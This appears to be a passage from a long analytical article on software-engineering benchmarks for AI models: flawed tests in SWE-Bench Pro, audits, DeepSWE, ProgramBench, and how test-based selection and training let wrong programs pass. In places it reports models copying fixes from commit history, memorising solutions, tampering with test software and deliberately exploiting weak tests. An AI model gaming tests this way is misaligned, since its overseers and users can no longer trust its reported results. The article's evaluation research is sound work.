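| Held-out | 858 | 12 other open-source projects | Scale AI keeps the tasks private |
| Commercial | 276 | 18 private code bases from startups | Scale AI publishes only the scores |

All the open-source projects use copyleft licences, which generally require anyone who distributes a modified version to share it on the same terms. Deng and Da expected this to discourage companies from training on the code. But the barrier is only legal, and anyone can still read and copy the code. The commercial code bases are better protected because they aren't public.

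To reduce false rejections, SWE-Bench Pro had people rewrite each issue and add a list of requirements based on the tests. For example, if a test checks for a particular error message, the requirements include that message. Where necessary, the writers also added an interface, which lists the names of the functions and classes that the tests use. In the pylint task, an interface would have given the model the required function name, `get_annotation`.

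One task in Pro is to add Google Books as a source of information for Open Library, an online book catalogue. The requirements give the name of a new function, `stage_from_google_books`, and the exact form of a web address. They also require the program to log a warning and skip a book if Google Books returns more than one result for it.

With a limit of 50 turns and $2 per task, GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks when given the added requirements and interface, and 8.4% without them. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 22.7% with them and 8.2% without. Deng and Da attribute the lower scores to tests that reject valid solutions. That probably explains much of the gap, but detailed requirements also make a task easier by settling design questions the model would otherwise have to work out.

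Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, a competing benchmark, cites the Google Books task as an example of an over-specified prompt. The task's instructions are about 6,000 characters long and mention around 39 names from the code. A senior engineer would rarely get such detailed instructions. Pro's level of detail reduces false rejections but makes its tasks somewhat less realistic, because the model has fewer decisions to make.

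Deng and Da also had people check the fail-to-pass tests and drop any that were irrelevant to the description or too broad. Dropping tests can only make a suite more lenient, and the procedure they describe, like the 2024 screening of SWE-bench, has no step for finding tests that are too weak.

Pro gained influence as developers moved away from Verified. The Center for AI Safety, for example, runs Pro for its public dashboard of AI progress and describes how in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*.

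### The July 2026 audit

Five months after recommending Pro, OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks in Pro's public set were broken. An automated filter first examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it, and flagged 286 of the 731. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, AI agents explored each project, ran tests and investigated why models had failed. Access to the code helped them distinguish missing requirements from those a programmer could work out by reading nearby files. A researcher made the final decision and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other review, five software engineers examined each task and formed an opinion before seeing the automated analysis. They identified 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

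Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag. The true number of broken tasks could therefore be higher, especially if the filter was worse at detecting some kinds of flaw than others.

OpenAI sorted the problems into four groups:

| Flaw | Effect on grading |
|---|---|
| Tests require details that the prompt doesn't specify | Correct solutions fail |
| The prompt leaves out a requirement that the model can't reasonably infer | Reasonable solutions fail |
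| Tests don't fully check the requested feature | Incomplete solutions pass |
| The prompt is misleading or contradicts the tests | Solutions that follow the prompt fail |

The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes another Open Library task in which the prompt calls for one space but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails. Adding detail to a prompt can prevent false rejections, but incorrect detail can cause them.

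The two reviews disagreed most about weak tests. The engineers chose weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all public tasks, while the agents did so in 4.1%. Weak tests are harder to notice from a model's failures because they let incomplete solutions pass.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro without naming a replacement. It called for experienced developers to write new benchmarks specifically for testing models, instead of adapting old pull requests.

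### How scores could reach 80%

OpenAI reported that the best score on Pro's public set had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. That score is consistent with 30% of the tasks being broken, because a broken task is not necessarily impossible to pass. If all of those tasks were impossible, no model could score more than 70%.

Some of the broken tasks have weak tests, which make them easier to pass. Without those, the agents' review found about 170 broken tasks and the engineers' review about 180. A model that failed all of these and passed everything else would score roughly 75–77%. A model that scored 80.3% failed only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks with unfair tests or faulty prompts. It could have guessed an unstated detail correctly, remembered the fix, or copied it.

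Some models could copy the answer from the project's commit history, the record of all its changes. According to The Decoder, the analytics firm Artificial Analysis discovered this and removed Pro from its index of coding agents in June 2026. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) also points to signs of memorisation, which OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged in footnotes to their Pro scores in spring 2026.

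The starting point also makes the increase look larger than it was. The 23.3% was GPT-5's score at its medium setting, with limits of 50 turns and $2 per task. In the main results of the same paper, GPT-5 scored 41.8% at its high setting, compared with 25.9% at that setting under the $2 limit. The best model in those results, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 43.6%. LLM Reference (2026), a site that tracks benchmark scores, attributes the 80.3% to Claude Fable 5, in results Anthropic published in June 2026.

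Even so, models got better at passing the other tasks. Suppose 219 of the 731 tasks (30%) are broken and the other 512 are sound. For a given overall score, a model's score on the sound tasks is lowest if it passed every broken task and highest if it passed as few broken tasks as possible.

| Model | Score on all 731 tasks | Lowest possible score on the sound tasks | Highest possible score on the sound tasks |
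|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, medium setting, with limits | 23.3% | 0% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.6% | 20% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.3% | 72% | 100% |

Claude Fable 5's lowest possible score is higher than the highest possible score for either of the others, so broken tasks cannot explain the whole increase. However, copying and memorisation may have contributed on the sound tasks too.

The commercial set offers some protection against that, because its code is private. The best score on it was 17.8% in Deng and Da's paper and had reached 47.1% by June 2026 in Wombatech's comparison of Pro scores. Models could hardly have memorised fixes that were never public, so much of the progress is probably real. However, OpenAI's audit covered only the public set, and nobody outside Scale AI can check how many of the commercial tasks are broken.

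### Where the benchmarks stand

Developers still use both benchmarks, though with less confidence. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed", but still cites the earlier error estimate of 5–10%. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 tasks, because the other 16 don't work reliably on its computers. To prevent models from copying the fix, it blocks internet access and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix.

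Anthropic reported a score of 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro for Claude Opus 5 in late July 2026, according to LLM Reference. Claude Fable 5 solved about eight more tasks, but OpenAI found at least 200 broken tasks in the benchmark, so a gap this small is very weak evidence of which model is better at programming.

The choice of benchmark can also change how models rank. When Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with DeepSWE in its index, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.5 rose from 65 points to 76 and passed Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, which had 73.

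Ganhotra notes that OpenAI released all of its reviewers' ratings in 2024 but did not publish its verdicts on individual tasks from either 2026 audit. Without those verdicts, other researchers can't check the audits or remove the broken tasks and recalculate old scores. Ganhotra argues that every leaderboard should come with a record of audit results, unstated test requirements and checks for leaked solutions, and a separate score for any cleaner subset. For Claude Fable 5 on Pro, such a record would replace the range of 72% to 100% with a single figure.

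## Benchmarks with tests written to check behaviour

A few benchmarks of the kind OpenAI called for in July 2026 already existed. They use tests written for the benchmark instead of a project's own, and these tests check what a program does rather than how its code is organised.

In the pylint task, for example, the tests reject any patch without a function called `get_annotation`. A behavioural test would instead run pyreverse on a small class and look at the diagram:

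```python
source = "class Dog:\n    name: str = None\n"
diagram = draw_diagram(source)      # runs pyreverse as a user would
assert "name : String" in diagram
```

This test accepts any patch that draws the right diagram, whatever its functions are called, but it still requires one exact piece of text. The user who opened the issue wrote `String`, while Python's name for the type is `str`, and a programmer could reasonably print either. The test writer has to state the format in the task description or write a test that accepts both, which is easier when one person writes the description and the tests together.

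Borrowed tests can also be wrong. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an essay from February 2026, describes a Pro task from the Flipt project. Flipt's `isnotoneof` operator should return true when a value is not in a list, but the test expects false for the value 3 and the list [5, 3.14159, 4]. Flipt's developers later fixed this mistake, but the benchmark uses the test from before the fix.

### DeepSWE

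For DeepSWE, Datacurve had software engineers invent tasks for existing open-source projects. Many are maintainers or core contributors of the projects they write for. The 113 tasks cover 91 code bases, so knowing one well helps very little. The solutions never become part of the projects, as Epoch AI notes, so there was no merged fix for a model to remember or copy when the benchmark came out.

According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, DeepSWE's prompts average 2,158 characters, less than half the length of Pro's, but its reference solutions add an average of 668 lines, about 5.5 times as many as Pro's.

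A function called `runHook`, which runs a function the user supplies, illustrates Datacurve's approach to testing. One test supplies an ordinary function and checks that it ran. A second supplies an asynchronous function, which finishes later, and checks that `runHook` waits for it. Neither test refers to any internal function. Both are needed because a patch that runs the function without waiting for it would pass the first test. Claude models often implemented one half of a two-part request like this and forgot the other, and VentureBeat reports that about two-thirds of the requirements Claude missed on DeepSWE followed this pattern.

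### Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Datacurve also compared the two benchmarks' grading. It drew 30 tasks at random from each and ran ten model configurations three times on every task. A language model then judged whether each patch did what the task asked. Noqta's *AI Coding Benchmarks Are Broken. Here's What to Measure* (2026) puts the number of runs reviewed at 789 for Pro and 735 for DeepSWE.

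| | SWE-Bench Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|
| Tests passed a patch that the judge considered wrong | 8.5% | 0.3% |
| Tests failed a patch that the judge considered correct | 24% | 1.1% |

These percentages are almost certainly shares of all runs, although Noqta takes the 24% to mean that nearly a quarter of correct patches failed. VentureBeat reports that Datacurve found wrong verdicts in about a third of the runs it reviewed, which matches the sum of 8.5% and 24%. If the figures were separate error rates for wrong and correct patches, the overall error rate could not exceed 24%. They could still be separate rates if someone got "a third" by mistakenly adding them.

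### How grading errors change a score

The two readings have quite different consequences. Suppose a model writes a correct patch for a share *s* of the tasks. The tests reject a share *r* of correct patches and accept a share *a* of wrong ones. The patches that pass are the correct ones that the tests don't reject, plus the wrong ones that they accept:

$$\text{observed score} = s(1-r) + (1-s)a = a + s(1-r-a)$$

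The second form shows that the score rises linearly from *a*, for a model that never succeeds, to 1 − *r*, for a perfect one. Any gap between two models shrinks to 1 − *r* − *a* times its true size.

If Datacurve's figures were separate rates, *r* would be 0.24 and *a* would be 0.085. A model with a true success rate of 60% would then score 0.6 × 0.76 + 0.4 × 0.085, or 49%.

If the 24% of runs wrongly failed and the 8.5% wrongly passed are shares of all runs, the tests' error rates on correct and wrong patches depend on how many runs passed. If 45% passed, the true success rate is 45 + 24 − 8.5 = 60.5%. The tests then rejected 40% of correct patches (24/60.5) and accepted 22% of wrong ones (8.5/39.5).

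| | Separate rates | Shares of all runs, if 45% passed |
|---|---|---|
| Score of a model that never succeeds | 8.5% | 22% |
| Score of a model that succeeds 60% of the time | 49% | 45% |
| Score of a perfect model | 76% | 60% |
| How large a 10-point gap appears | 6.8 points | 3.9 points |

So on the more likely reading, Pro's tests were considerably worse than they appear from the published percentages. On either reading, the errors change a 60% DeepSWE score by less than one point.

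However, the best score on Pro's public set is 80.3%, above both ceilings. The formula assumes that the tests treat every model's patches alike, but a model that has seen the original fix can pass tests that reject other correct patches. The sample was also small. If seven of the 30 tasks rejected every correct patch, they could produce nearly all the false rejections. With seven such tasks in a sample of 30, their share of the whole benchmark could be anywhere from about 10% to 42%.

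Grading errors do not fully explain why models' scores are so close on Pro. VentureBeat reports that the same models' scores span 30 points on Pro and 70 on DeepSWE, and Noqta concludes that Pro's grading had hidden the difference. But Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 39% on Pro and zero on DeepSWE. Based on the table above, a model that solved nothing would score at most 22% on Pro, so Haiku probably solved some of Pro's tasks, and DeepSWE's tasks are harder.

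The prompts also differ, since Pro's tell agents not to modify any tests and DeepSWE's don't mention tests. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote and ran its own tests in 28% of its Pro runs, compared with more than 80% on DeepSWE.

### Outside checks

Datacurve sells training data for coding models and was auditing a rival, Scale AI, so it benefits commercially if its own benchmark looks more reliable. However, it published its tasks, harness and model runs, so others can check them. The audit measured how often the tests and the judge disagreed, which is not a true error rate, as notes on a talk by Datacurve point out. For DeepSWE, they disagreed in only about ten of 735 runs, so the judge must have made few mistakes there, unless it missed the same faults as the tests.

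Others, including OpenAI in its July 2026 audit, have also found serious problems in Pro. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* used Claude to audit 100 random tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common problem. In one task, users should be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

This seems to conflict with Datacurve's result, in which false rejections were nearly three times as common as false acceptances, because the two audits counted different things. A lenient test is a flaw in the task even if no model ever submits a wrong patch that passes it, but it causes a false acceptance only when a model does.

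DeepSWE has had less outside scrutiny. Five days after its release, *Auditing DeepSWE* (Kim, 2026) checked whether the benchmark's reference solutions passed their own tests. All 113 failed at first because Kim's machine lacked software that the harness needed. After Kim fixed that, four still failed, even when run alone. Kim could not tell whether the cause was a broken task, a flaky test (one that passes or fails unpredictably) or a change in the computing environment. If no solution could pass those four tasks, the highest possible score would be 96.5%.

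*DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) describes a revision that Datacurve released in June 2026. The revision removed flaky tests and fixed problems caused by changes in outside libraries, both possible causes of the failures Kim found. The harness now also tests the agent's finished patch in a fresh environment, so an agent can't pass by tampering with the test software. The test report lists every test by name, and a test that didn't run counts as missing instead of passed.

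Most scores changed by only a few points, but Gemini 3.5 Flash rose from 28% to 37% on the same tasks. GPT-5.5 fell from 70% to 67% at its highest setting, and Claude Fable 5, which was new to the benchmark, took first place with 70%. Datacurve changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell which changes affected the scores.

### ProgramBench

Even a behavioural test for an existing code base has to call that code, so whoever writes the test must settle some names in advance. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by having models rebuild whole programs. The model receives a compiled program, which it can run but not read, and the program's documentation. It has to write a program that behaves the same way, in any programming language. The 200 originals range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video software FFmpeg.

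The tests run the finished program and compare its output, exit code or files with the original's. The original program is therefore the oracle, and a correct copy must reproduce even its bugs. For example, if a calendar program treats 1900 as a leap year, the copy must too.

An AI agent wrote the 248,853 tests, with a median of 770 per task. It tried inputs on the original program, turned the results into assertions, and used line coverage to find code it had not yet reached. Yang and colleagues had the agent revise weak assertions, such as those that only check whether the program exits normally, which reduced the share of tests that a dummy program could pass from 18.5% to 3.7%. They discarded the rest of these tests, as well as any that the original program failed. A test that the dummy fails may still accept a program that is only partly correct.

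In a sample of 100 projects, the generated tests covered an average of 79.7% of the lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. But many of those projects had no developer-written tests of the whole program. In 12 projects that had them, the developers' tests covered slightly more of the lines than the generated tests, 66.1% compared with 62.2%.

None of the nine models that Yang and colleagues tested passed all the tests for any task. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95% of the tests on 3% of the tasks. A week after the release, GPT-5.5 became the first model to solve a task, according to Snorkel AI's *Benchtalks* (2026).

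These low scores partly reflect the scoring rule. If a program had a 99.5% chance of passing each of 770 independent tests, it would pass them all only about 2% of the time. Real tests overlap, so the actual chance would be higher, but one unfair test is enough to make a task unsolvable. Epoch AI has a similar benchmark, and *MirrorCode* (O'Connell, 2026) reports that AI can rebuild entire programs without seeing the source code.

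Yang and colleagues argue that their tests are fair because a model can discover any expected behaviour by running the same command on the original program. Their audit of all 200 tasks found no test that used an undocumented command, but *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* gives a counterexample. The tests for seqtk, a tool for analysing biological sequences, use two commands, including `kfreq`, that don't appear in the documentation given to the model. A model could run `kfreq` on the original program only if it guessed the command's name.

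A comment on the same essay points to a task in which the benchmark ignores 79 tests, about a tenth of the total, because the original program fails them. Ignoring them is right, and they don't affect scores, but their number suggests that the agent often wrote down wrong or unstable expectations.

Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted* is a set of 50 new tasks in the same format, with more quality control. Five models write tests for each program in up to 15 independent runs, and a further step removes redundant tests. Redundant tests distort partial scores, though they don't affect whether a program passes every test. If 300 of 770 tests checked variations of the help message, a program that got only the help message right would score 39%.

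Vetto also uses agents to inspect each task, repair the faults they find and try to cheat. Human reviewers handle unclear cases and make the final decision. This should catch more problems than a single automatic filter would, though agents built on similar models may overlook the same ones.

### What purpose-written tests cost and still miss

Writing tasks from scratch takes expert time, so these benchmarks tend to be small. If DeepSWE's 113 tasks are a sample of the work that matters, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 8 points. The margins on Datacurve's leaderboard are mostly smaller because they reflect only how much a model's results vary between runs. Comparing two models on the same tasks is more precise, but Claude Fable 5's three-point lead over GPT-5.5 is still weak evidence that it is the better model.

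DeepSWE also has no tasks in Java or C++, as VentureBeat notes, and few that involve finding bugs or reorganising existing code.

Datacurve published its reference solutions along with the tasks, so later models may train on them. LLM Reference's *DeepSWE 1.1* lists a top score of 79.0% on version 1.1 as of October 2026, from Meta's own test of Muse Wonder Full. That score could reflect better programming, exposure to the solutions, or both.

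Fixed tests also limit how open-ended a task can be. Datacurve acknowledges that its prompts sometimes hint at a method, and is considering adding language models as graders so that prompts can specify less. In Senior SWE-Bench, Snorkel AI already has an agent write behavioural tests tailored to each submitted solution, following instructions from experts. This allows the benchmark to grade designs that nobody anticipated, but the tests may be harder for one submission than for another.

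Language models can also disagree about the same evidence. When Yang and colleagues asked nine AI judges whether models with internet access had cheated, the judges disagreed on 40–57% of tasks for the three stronger models. Judging whether a patch is correct can be just as hard, though it is a different question.

*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) describes a benchmark from the coding platform Replit that grades whole products. Models build 17 web products through 241 feature requests, and an agent then uses each finished product in a browser to work through a set of test plans. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans but produced a fully working product in at most 65% of their attempts. Each product has 32 plans on average. If a model had an independent 98% chance of passing each one, it would produce a fully working product only 52% of the time, so a small failure rate on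 individual features is enough to explain the gap.

Aniva, Sun and colleagues argue in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests* that no finite amount of curation can make passing tests a guarantee of correctness. When people write the description and the tests together, one misunderstanding can also affect both. An author who forgets the century rule may write a leap-year task whose reference solution and tests both treat 1900 as a leap year. Kim's check would not detect this error, because the reference solution would pass.

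## What happens when code is selected or trained to pass tests

A benchmark usually runs its hidden tests on a finished program. A system can also use tests to choose which program to produce, by writing many candidates, running the tests on each and returning one that passes. A pass is then weaker evidence of correctness, because the search finds both correct programs and wrong programs that pass, and the wrong ones may be more common.

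Suppose a system writes 1,000 candidates for a task. Ten are correct and pass every test, and another 40 are wrong but pass too.

| | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | 10 | 0 |
| **Wrong** | 40 | 950 |

These tests reject 96% of the wrong programs, but a program that passes has only a one-in-five chance of being correct, because only 1% of the candidates were correct to begin with. A passing program is still 20 times as likely to be correct as a candidate chosen at random.

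Now suppose a programmer who gets such tasks right 60% of the time writes a single program, and the same tests again accept about 4% of wrong programs. A pass then means a 97% chance that the program is correct. In general, if a share *s* of the candidates are correct, and the tests reject a share *r* of correct programs and accept a share *a* of wrong ones,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{s(1-r)}{s(1-r) + (1-s)a}$$

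Writing more candidates for the task doesn't raise this figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, considers a system that writes *N* candidates and returns one at random from those that pass. If a share *t* of candidates pass, and a share *c* are correct and pass, the chance that the system returns a correct program is

$$\frac{c}{t}\left(1-(1-t)^N\right)$$

In the example, *t* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.01.

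| Candidates written | Chance that at least one is correct | Chance that the system returns a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 8% |
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 20% |

With 1,000 candidates, the system has almost certainly written a correct program, but the tests can't distinguish it from the wrong programs that also pass.

### Program repair before language models

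Researchers in automated program repair ran into this problem years before language models could write useful patches. GenProg, a repair system, makes random changes to a faulty program by deleting code or inserting code copied from elsewhere in the program. It favours the versions that pass more tests, combines and changes them again, and stops when one passes every test.

GenProg's creators reported that it fixed 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. Qi and colleagues checked the patches and found that only 18 of those defects had a patch that really passed the tests, and only 2 had a correct one. Some of the acceptance tests checked only whether the program exited normally.

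Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. If a test fails because a feature crashes, removing the feature can make the test pass, and no other test will fail if none of them uses that feature. To see how far deletion alone could go, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that only removes functionality. It deletes a line or block, makes a condition always true or false, or makes a function return early. Kali found plausible patches for 27 defects and correct ones for 3, slightly better than GenProg, without writing any new logic.

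Qi and colleagues then added tests that exposed GenProg's wrong patches and ran it again on the same defects, but it produced no patches. The better tests rejected wrong patches, but they couldn't help GenProg find a fix that its search couldn't reach.

Smith, Barr and colleagues used two separate test suites to measure the problem in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015). They collected 998 faulty student versions of six small C programs assigned in an introductory course. The instructor had written one suite from the assignment descriptions, and a tool generated most of the other to cover every branch of a reference solution. GenProg and a second repair system, TrpAutoRepair, used the instructor's tests to build patches, and the researchers held out the other suite to check the patches.

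Each system patched more than half of the programs it tried. But the median patch, which passed all the tests used to build it, passed only 75% of the held-out tests. Smith and colleagues call this overfitting. Even without contamination, a patch can fit the tests that guided it and still fail others for the same specification.

One example comes from an assignment to return the median of three numbers. Here the researchers reversed the roles of the suites and used the generated tests to build the patch. GenProg rearranged a student's code so that it included this rule:

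```c
if (n2 < n1)
    return n3;
```

The rule returns the third number whenever the second is smaller than the first. Only one of the six generated tests had such an input, and the rule happened to give the right answer for it.

| Input | Right answer | Patched program returns | Use of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | Building the patch |
| 8, 2, 6 | 6 | 6 | Held out |
| 6, 2, 8 | 6 | 8 | Held out |
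| 8, 6, 2 | 6 | 2 | Held out |

The student's faulty version passed six of the instructor's seven tests, but the patched version passed only five, so the repair made the program worse. Smith and colleagues found that this was a general risk for programs that already passed most of their tests.

The students' own fixes also failed held-out tests, and the researchers found no significant difference between their results and those of the repair systems. The students knew how many of the instructor's tests they had passed but never saw the tests, so many of their failures were probably ordinary mistakes, not attempts to fit particular tests. A gap between results on two test suites doesn't show whether ordinary mistakes or fitting to the tests caused it.

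A larger search can make the problem worse. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (Long and Rinard, 2016) studied two newer repair systems, SPR and Prophet, on 69 defects. Long and Rinard varied where the systems could change the program and what kinds of changes they could make, and gave each run 12 hours. Prophet first tries the candidates that most resemble successful human patches.

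| Prophet's results | Standard search | Largest search |
|---|---|---|
| Defects with a correct patch among the possible candidates | 19 | 24 |
| The first patch to pass was correct | 15 | 6 |
| A wrong patch passed first | 4 | 11 |
| No patch passed within 12 hours | 0 | 7 |

The larger search included correct patches for five more defects, but Prophet returned nine fewer correct patches. In 11 cases, a wrong patch passed the tests before Prophet reached a correct one, and in the other seven Prophet ran out of time.

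### Repeated sampling from language models

Language models write much better candidates than these systems did, but selection by tests has the same limit. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs using the original HumanEval and MBPP tests, then checked those programs with the larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites. Programs from weaker models were more likely to pass the original tests and fail the larger suites. Some weaker models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited attempts, because too many of their passing programs were wrong.

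Stroebl and colleagues also considered the harm done by returning a wrong program. When they set that harm at four times the benefit of returning a correct program, the best number of attempts was at most five for each of the four models they plotted. Beyond that number, more attempts did more harm than good, even if they cost nothing to run.

This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks, on which half of a model's candidates are correct, and 50 hard ones like the one in the 1,000-candidate example. If the model makes one attempt at each task, about 11% of the programs that pass are wrong. If it keeps trying each task until a program passes, 42% of the passing programs are wrong, because most of the later passes come from hard tasks.

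Iyengar later measured the share of a model's wrong programs that pass HumanEval's original tests. Across 17 models, this share rose with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, though stronger models make fewer mistakes overall. This doesn't contradict the result of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of passing programs that were wrong.

Suppose a weak model writes 10 correct programs out of 100 and a strong one writes 90. At Iyengar's rates, one or two of the weak model's 90 wrong programs pass, making up about 12% of its passes. About three of the strong model's 10 wrong programs pass, but they make up only 3% of its passes. A developer who switches to a better model can therefore trust a pass more, but should expect the remaining errors to be harder to catch with the same tests.

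Filters can also reject correct programs. Iyengar studied a setup in which a language model scored an agent's patches for correctness on SWE-bench Verified. When the agent wrote one patch per task, discarding patches that scored below 0.5 lowered its success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the filter removed some correct patches and there were no others to replace them. Strict filtering became worthwhile only when the agent wrote at least four patches per task.

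### Tests as a training reward

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes programs, a harness runs tests on them, and training makes the model more likely to write programs like those that passed. A simpler method is to collect the programs that passed and train the model to imitate them. With either method, a wrong program that passes counts as a success.

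If training made every passing program in the earlier 1,000-candidate example more likely by the same factor, until the model wrote only passing programs, its pass rate on the task would rise from 5% to 100% and its share of correct programs from 1% to 20%. The model would be 20 times as likely to write a correct program, but the gap between its pass rate and its true success rate would grow from 4 percentage points to 80. If the incorrect programs that pass share a flaw, such as failing to handle empty lists, the model may repeat it on other tasks.

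Real training is more complicated than this, and its effect depends on which kinds of program the model learns to write more often. Stroebl and colleagues suggest that imperfect tests limit the value of training data selected this way, but they did not train models to test this.

A common way to look for the problem is to compare results on visible tests, which the model or agent can use, with results on held-out tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for coding agents on 30 tasks, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The specification also requires the combinations, and a reference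 solution passes both suites.

The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often did much worse on the held-out tests. For Claude Code, the gap between the two averaged about 43 to 48 percentage points with each of three search strategies. Gaps tended to be larger on larger programs. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks where it had over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller gaps, but giving the agents more steps did not reliably close them.

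Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well without doing what the task intended. That label is too broad, because combining features is harder than implementing them separately, so an imperfect program written in good faith would also do worse on the held-out tests. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of training with test results as the reward, likewise does not treat passing visible tests and failing hidden ones as proof of reward hacking. Some agents do deliberately exploit weaknesses in tests, but the size of the gap doesn't show how often they do.

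The SpecBench agents revised their code in response to test results, but the experiment did not train the underlying models. It gives direct evidence about using tests to search for code, but only indirect evidence about using them to train models. An experiment could measure the effect of training directly by comparing held-out results before and after training on the visible tests. For either use, the gap between visible and held-out results shows that visible tests can badly overstate the quality of a large program.

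### When one model writes the code and the tests

Agents often write their own tests, because a new task may not come with any. These tests can catch slips in the code, such as a loop that stops too early. They are much less likely to catch a misunderstanding of the task. Suppose a shop offers free delivery on orders over £50 and charges £4 otherwise. A model that reads "over £50" as "£50 or more" might write:

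```python
def delivery_fee(total):
    return 0 if total >= 50 else 4

assert delivery_fee(50) == 0
```

The test checks the most useful input, an order of exactly £50, but its expected answer comes from the same misreading as the code. The suite has complete coverage, and mutation analysis makes it look even better. Changing `>=` to `>` makes the test fail, which counts as a detected fault even though the change would fix the function.

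Having a separate author write the tests helps less when both authors tend to misread the same tasks. Suppose each misreads 10% of tasks, and each task can be misread in only one way. If their mistakes are independent, both misread 1% of tasks. But if all the misreadings occur on the 20% of tasks with confusing descriptions, and each author independently misreads half of those, both misread 5% of all tasks. If the code and the tests come from a single reading, they are both wrong on 10% of tasks.

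Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment with 27 versions of one program showed that different versions are unlikely to make independent mistakes in practice. Smith and colleagues tried to exploit differences between GenProg's patches by running several for the same program and returning the most common answer, but this did no better than a single patch.

Different language models overlap in their mistakes too. Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of two models from different companies, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B, on a set of mathematics problems. If their failures had been independent, using both models would have raised the share of problems solved by at least one of them by about 5 percentage points. The actual gain was 1.6 points. In a separate experiment, eight language models judged mathematics answers, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at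 least six of them. These results are for mathematics, but they are a reason to expect less from a second model's tests than a calculation assuming independent failures would suggest.

In *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (2025), Wu and colleagues used language models to generate patches and tests for 449 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. They then checked the patches that passed the generated tests against the benchmark's own tests. They also report the results after the system had revised its patches using feedback from the generated tests.

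| Model | Stage | Passed the generated tests | Also passed the benchmark's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | First patch | 229 | 179 (78%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | After revision | 251 | 187 (75%) |
| GPT-4o | First patch | 176 | 118 (67%) |
| GPT-4o | After revision | 198 | 127 (64%) |

For each model, revision added 22 patches that passed the generated tests, but the number that also passed the benchmark's tests rose by only eight for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nine for GPT-4o. Patches that passed the generated tests only after revision were roughly half as likely to pass the benchmark's tests as those that passed on the first attempt.

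The generated tests were part of the cause. *Heterogeneous Prompting and Execution Feedback for SWE Issue Test Generation and Selection* (2025), which introduced the test generator, reports that with Claude 3.7 Sonnet it produced fail-to-pass tests for 63.0% of these tasks. The benchmark's own tests also reject some correct patches.

Even a fail-to-pass test may be bad at judging other patches. Wu and colleagues' benchmark, SWEPatchTest, runs generated tests on a large collection of alternative patches for 619 tasks. The best test generator produced fail-to-pass tests for 59% of tasks, but its tests also accepted every sampled patch labelled correct and rejected every one labelled wrong in only 9% of tasks. This is a very strict standard, and the labels come from the benchmarks' own imperfect tests. But an agent choosing between patches needs tests that distinguish correct patches from wrong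 ones, and tests that merely reproduce the bug often fail to do this.

### How much stronger tests help

Stronger tests can make selection far more reliable. If better tests reject 36 of the 40 wrong programs that passed in the 1,000-candidate example and still pass the 10 correct ones, the share of passing programs that are correct rises from 20% (10 of 50) to 71% (10 of 14).

Long and Rinard found a similar difference in real programs. The PHP interpreter had 8,471 tests, about eleven times as many as any other program in the study. In Prophet's standard search, 18 of the 285 patches that passed PHP's tests were correct (6%), compared with 7 of 2,564 (0.3%) for the other programs. Prophet's ranking also mattered less for PHP. A developer who reviewed up to ten passing patches per defect would have found a correct one for 11 PHP defects in Prophet's order and for about 10 in a random order.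 For the other programs, the figures were five and two. The programs differ in other ways, but Long and Rinard attribute the large difference in wrong patches to PHP's stronger test suite.

The results of Smith and colleagues support the same conclusion. When they gave the repair systems a larger share of the instructor's tests, the patches passed more held-out tests. Patches built with the instructor's tests also did better on held-out tests than patches built with the generated ones.

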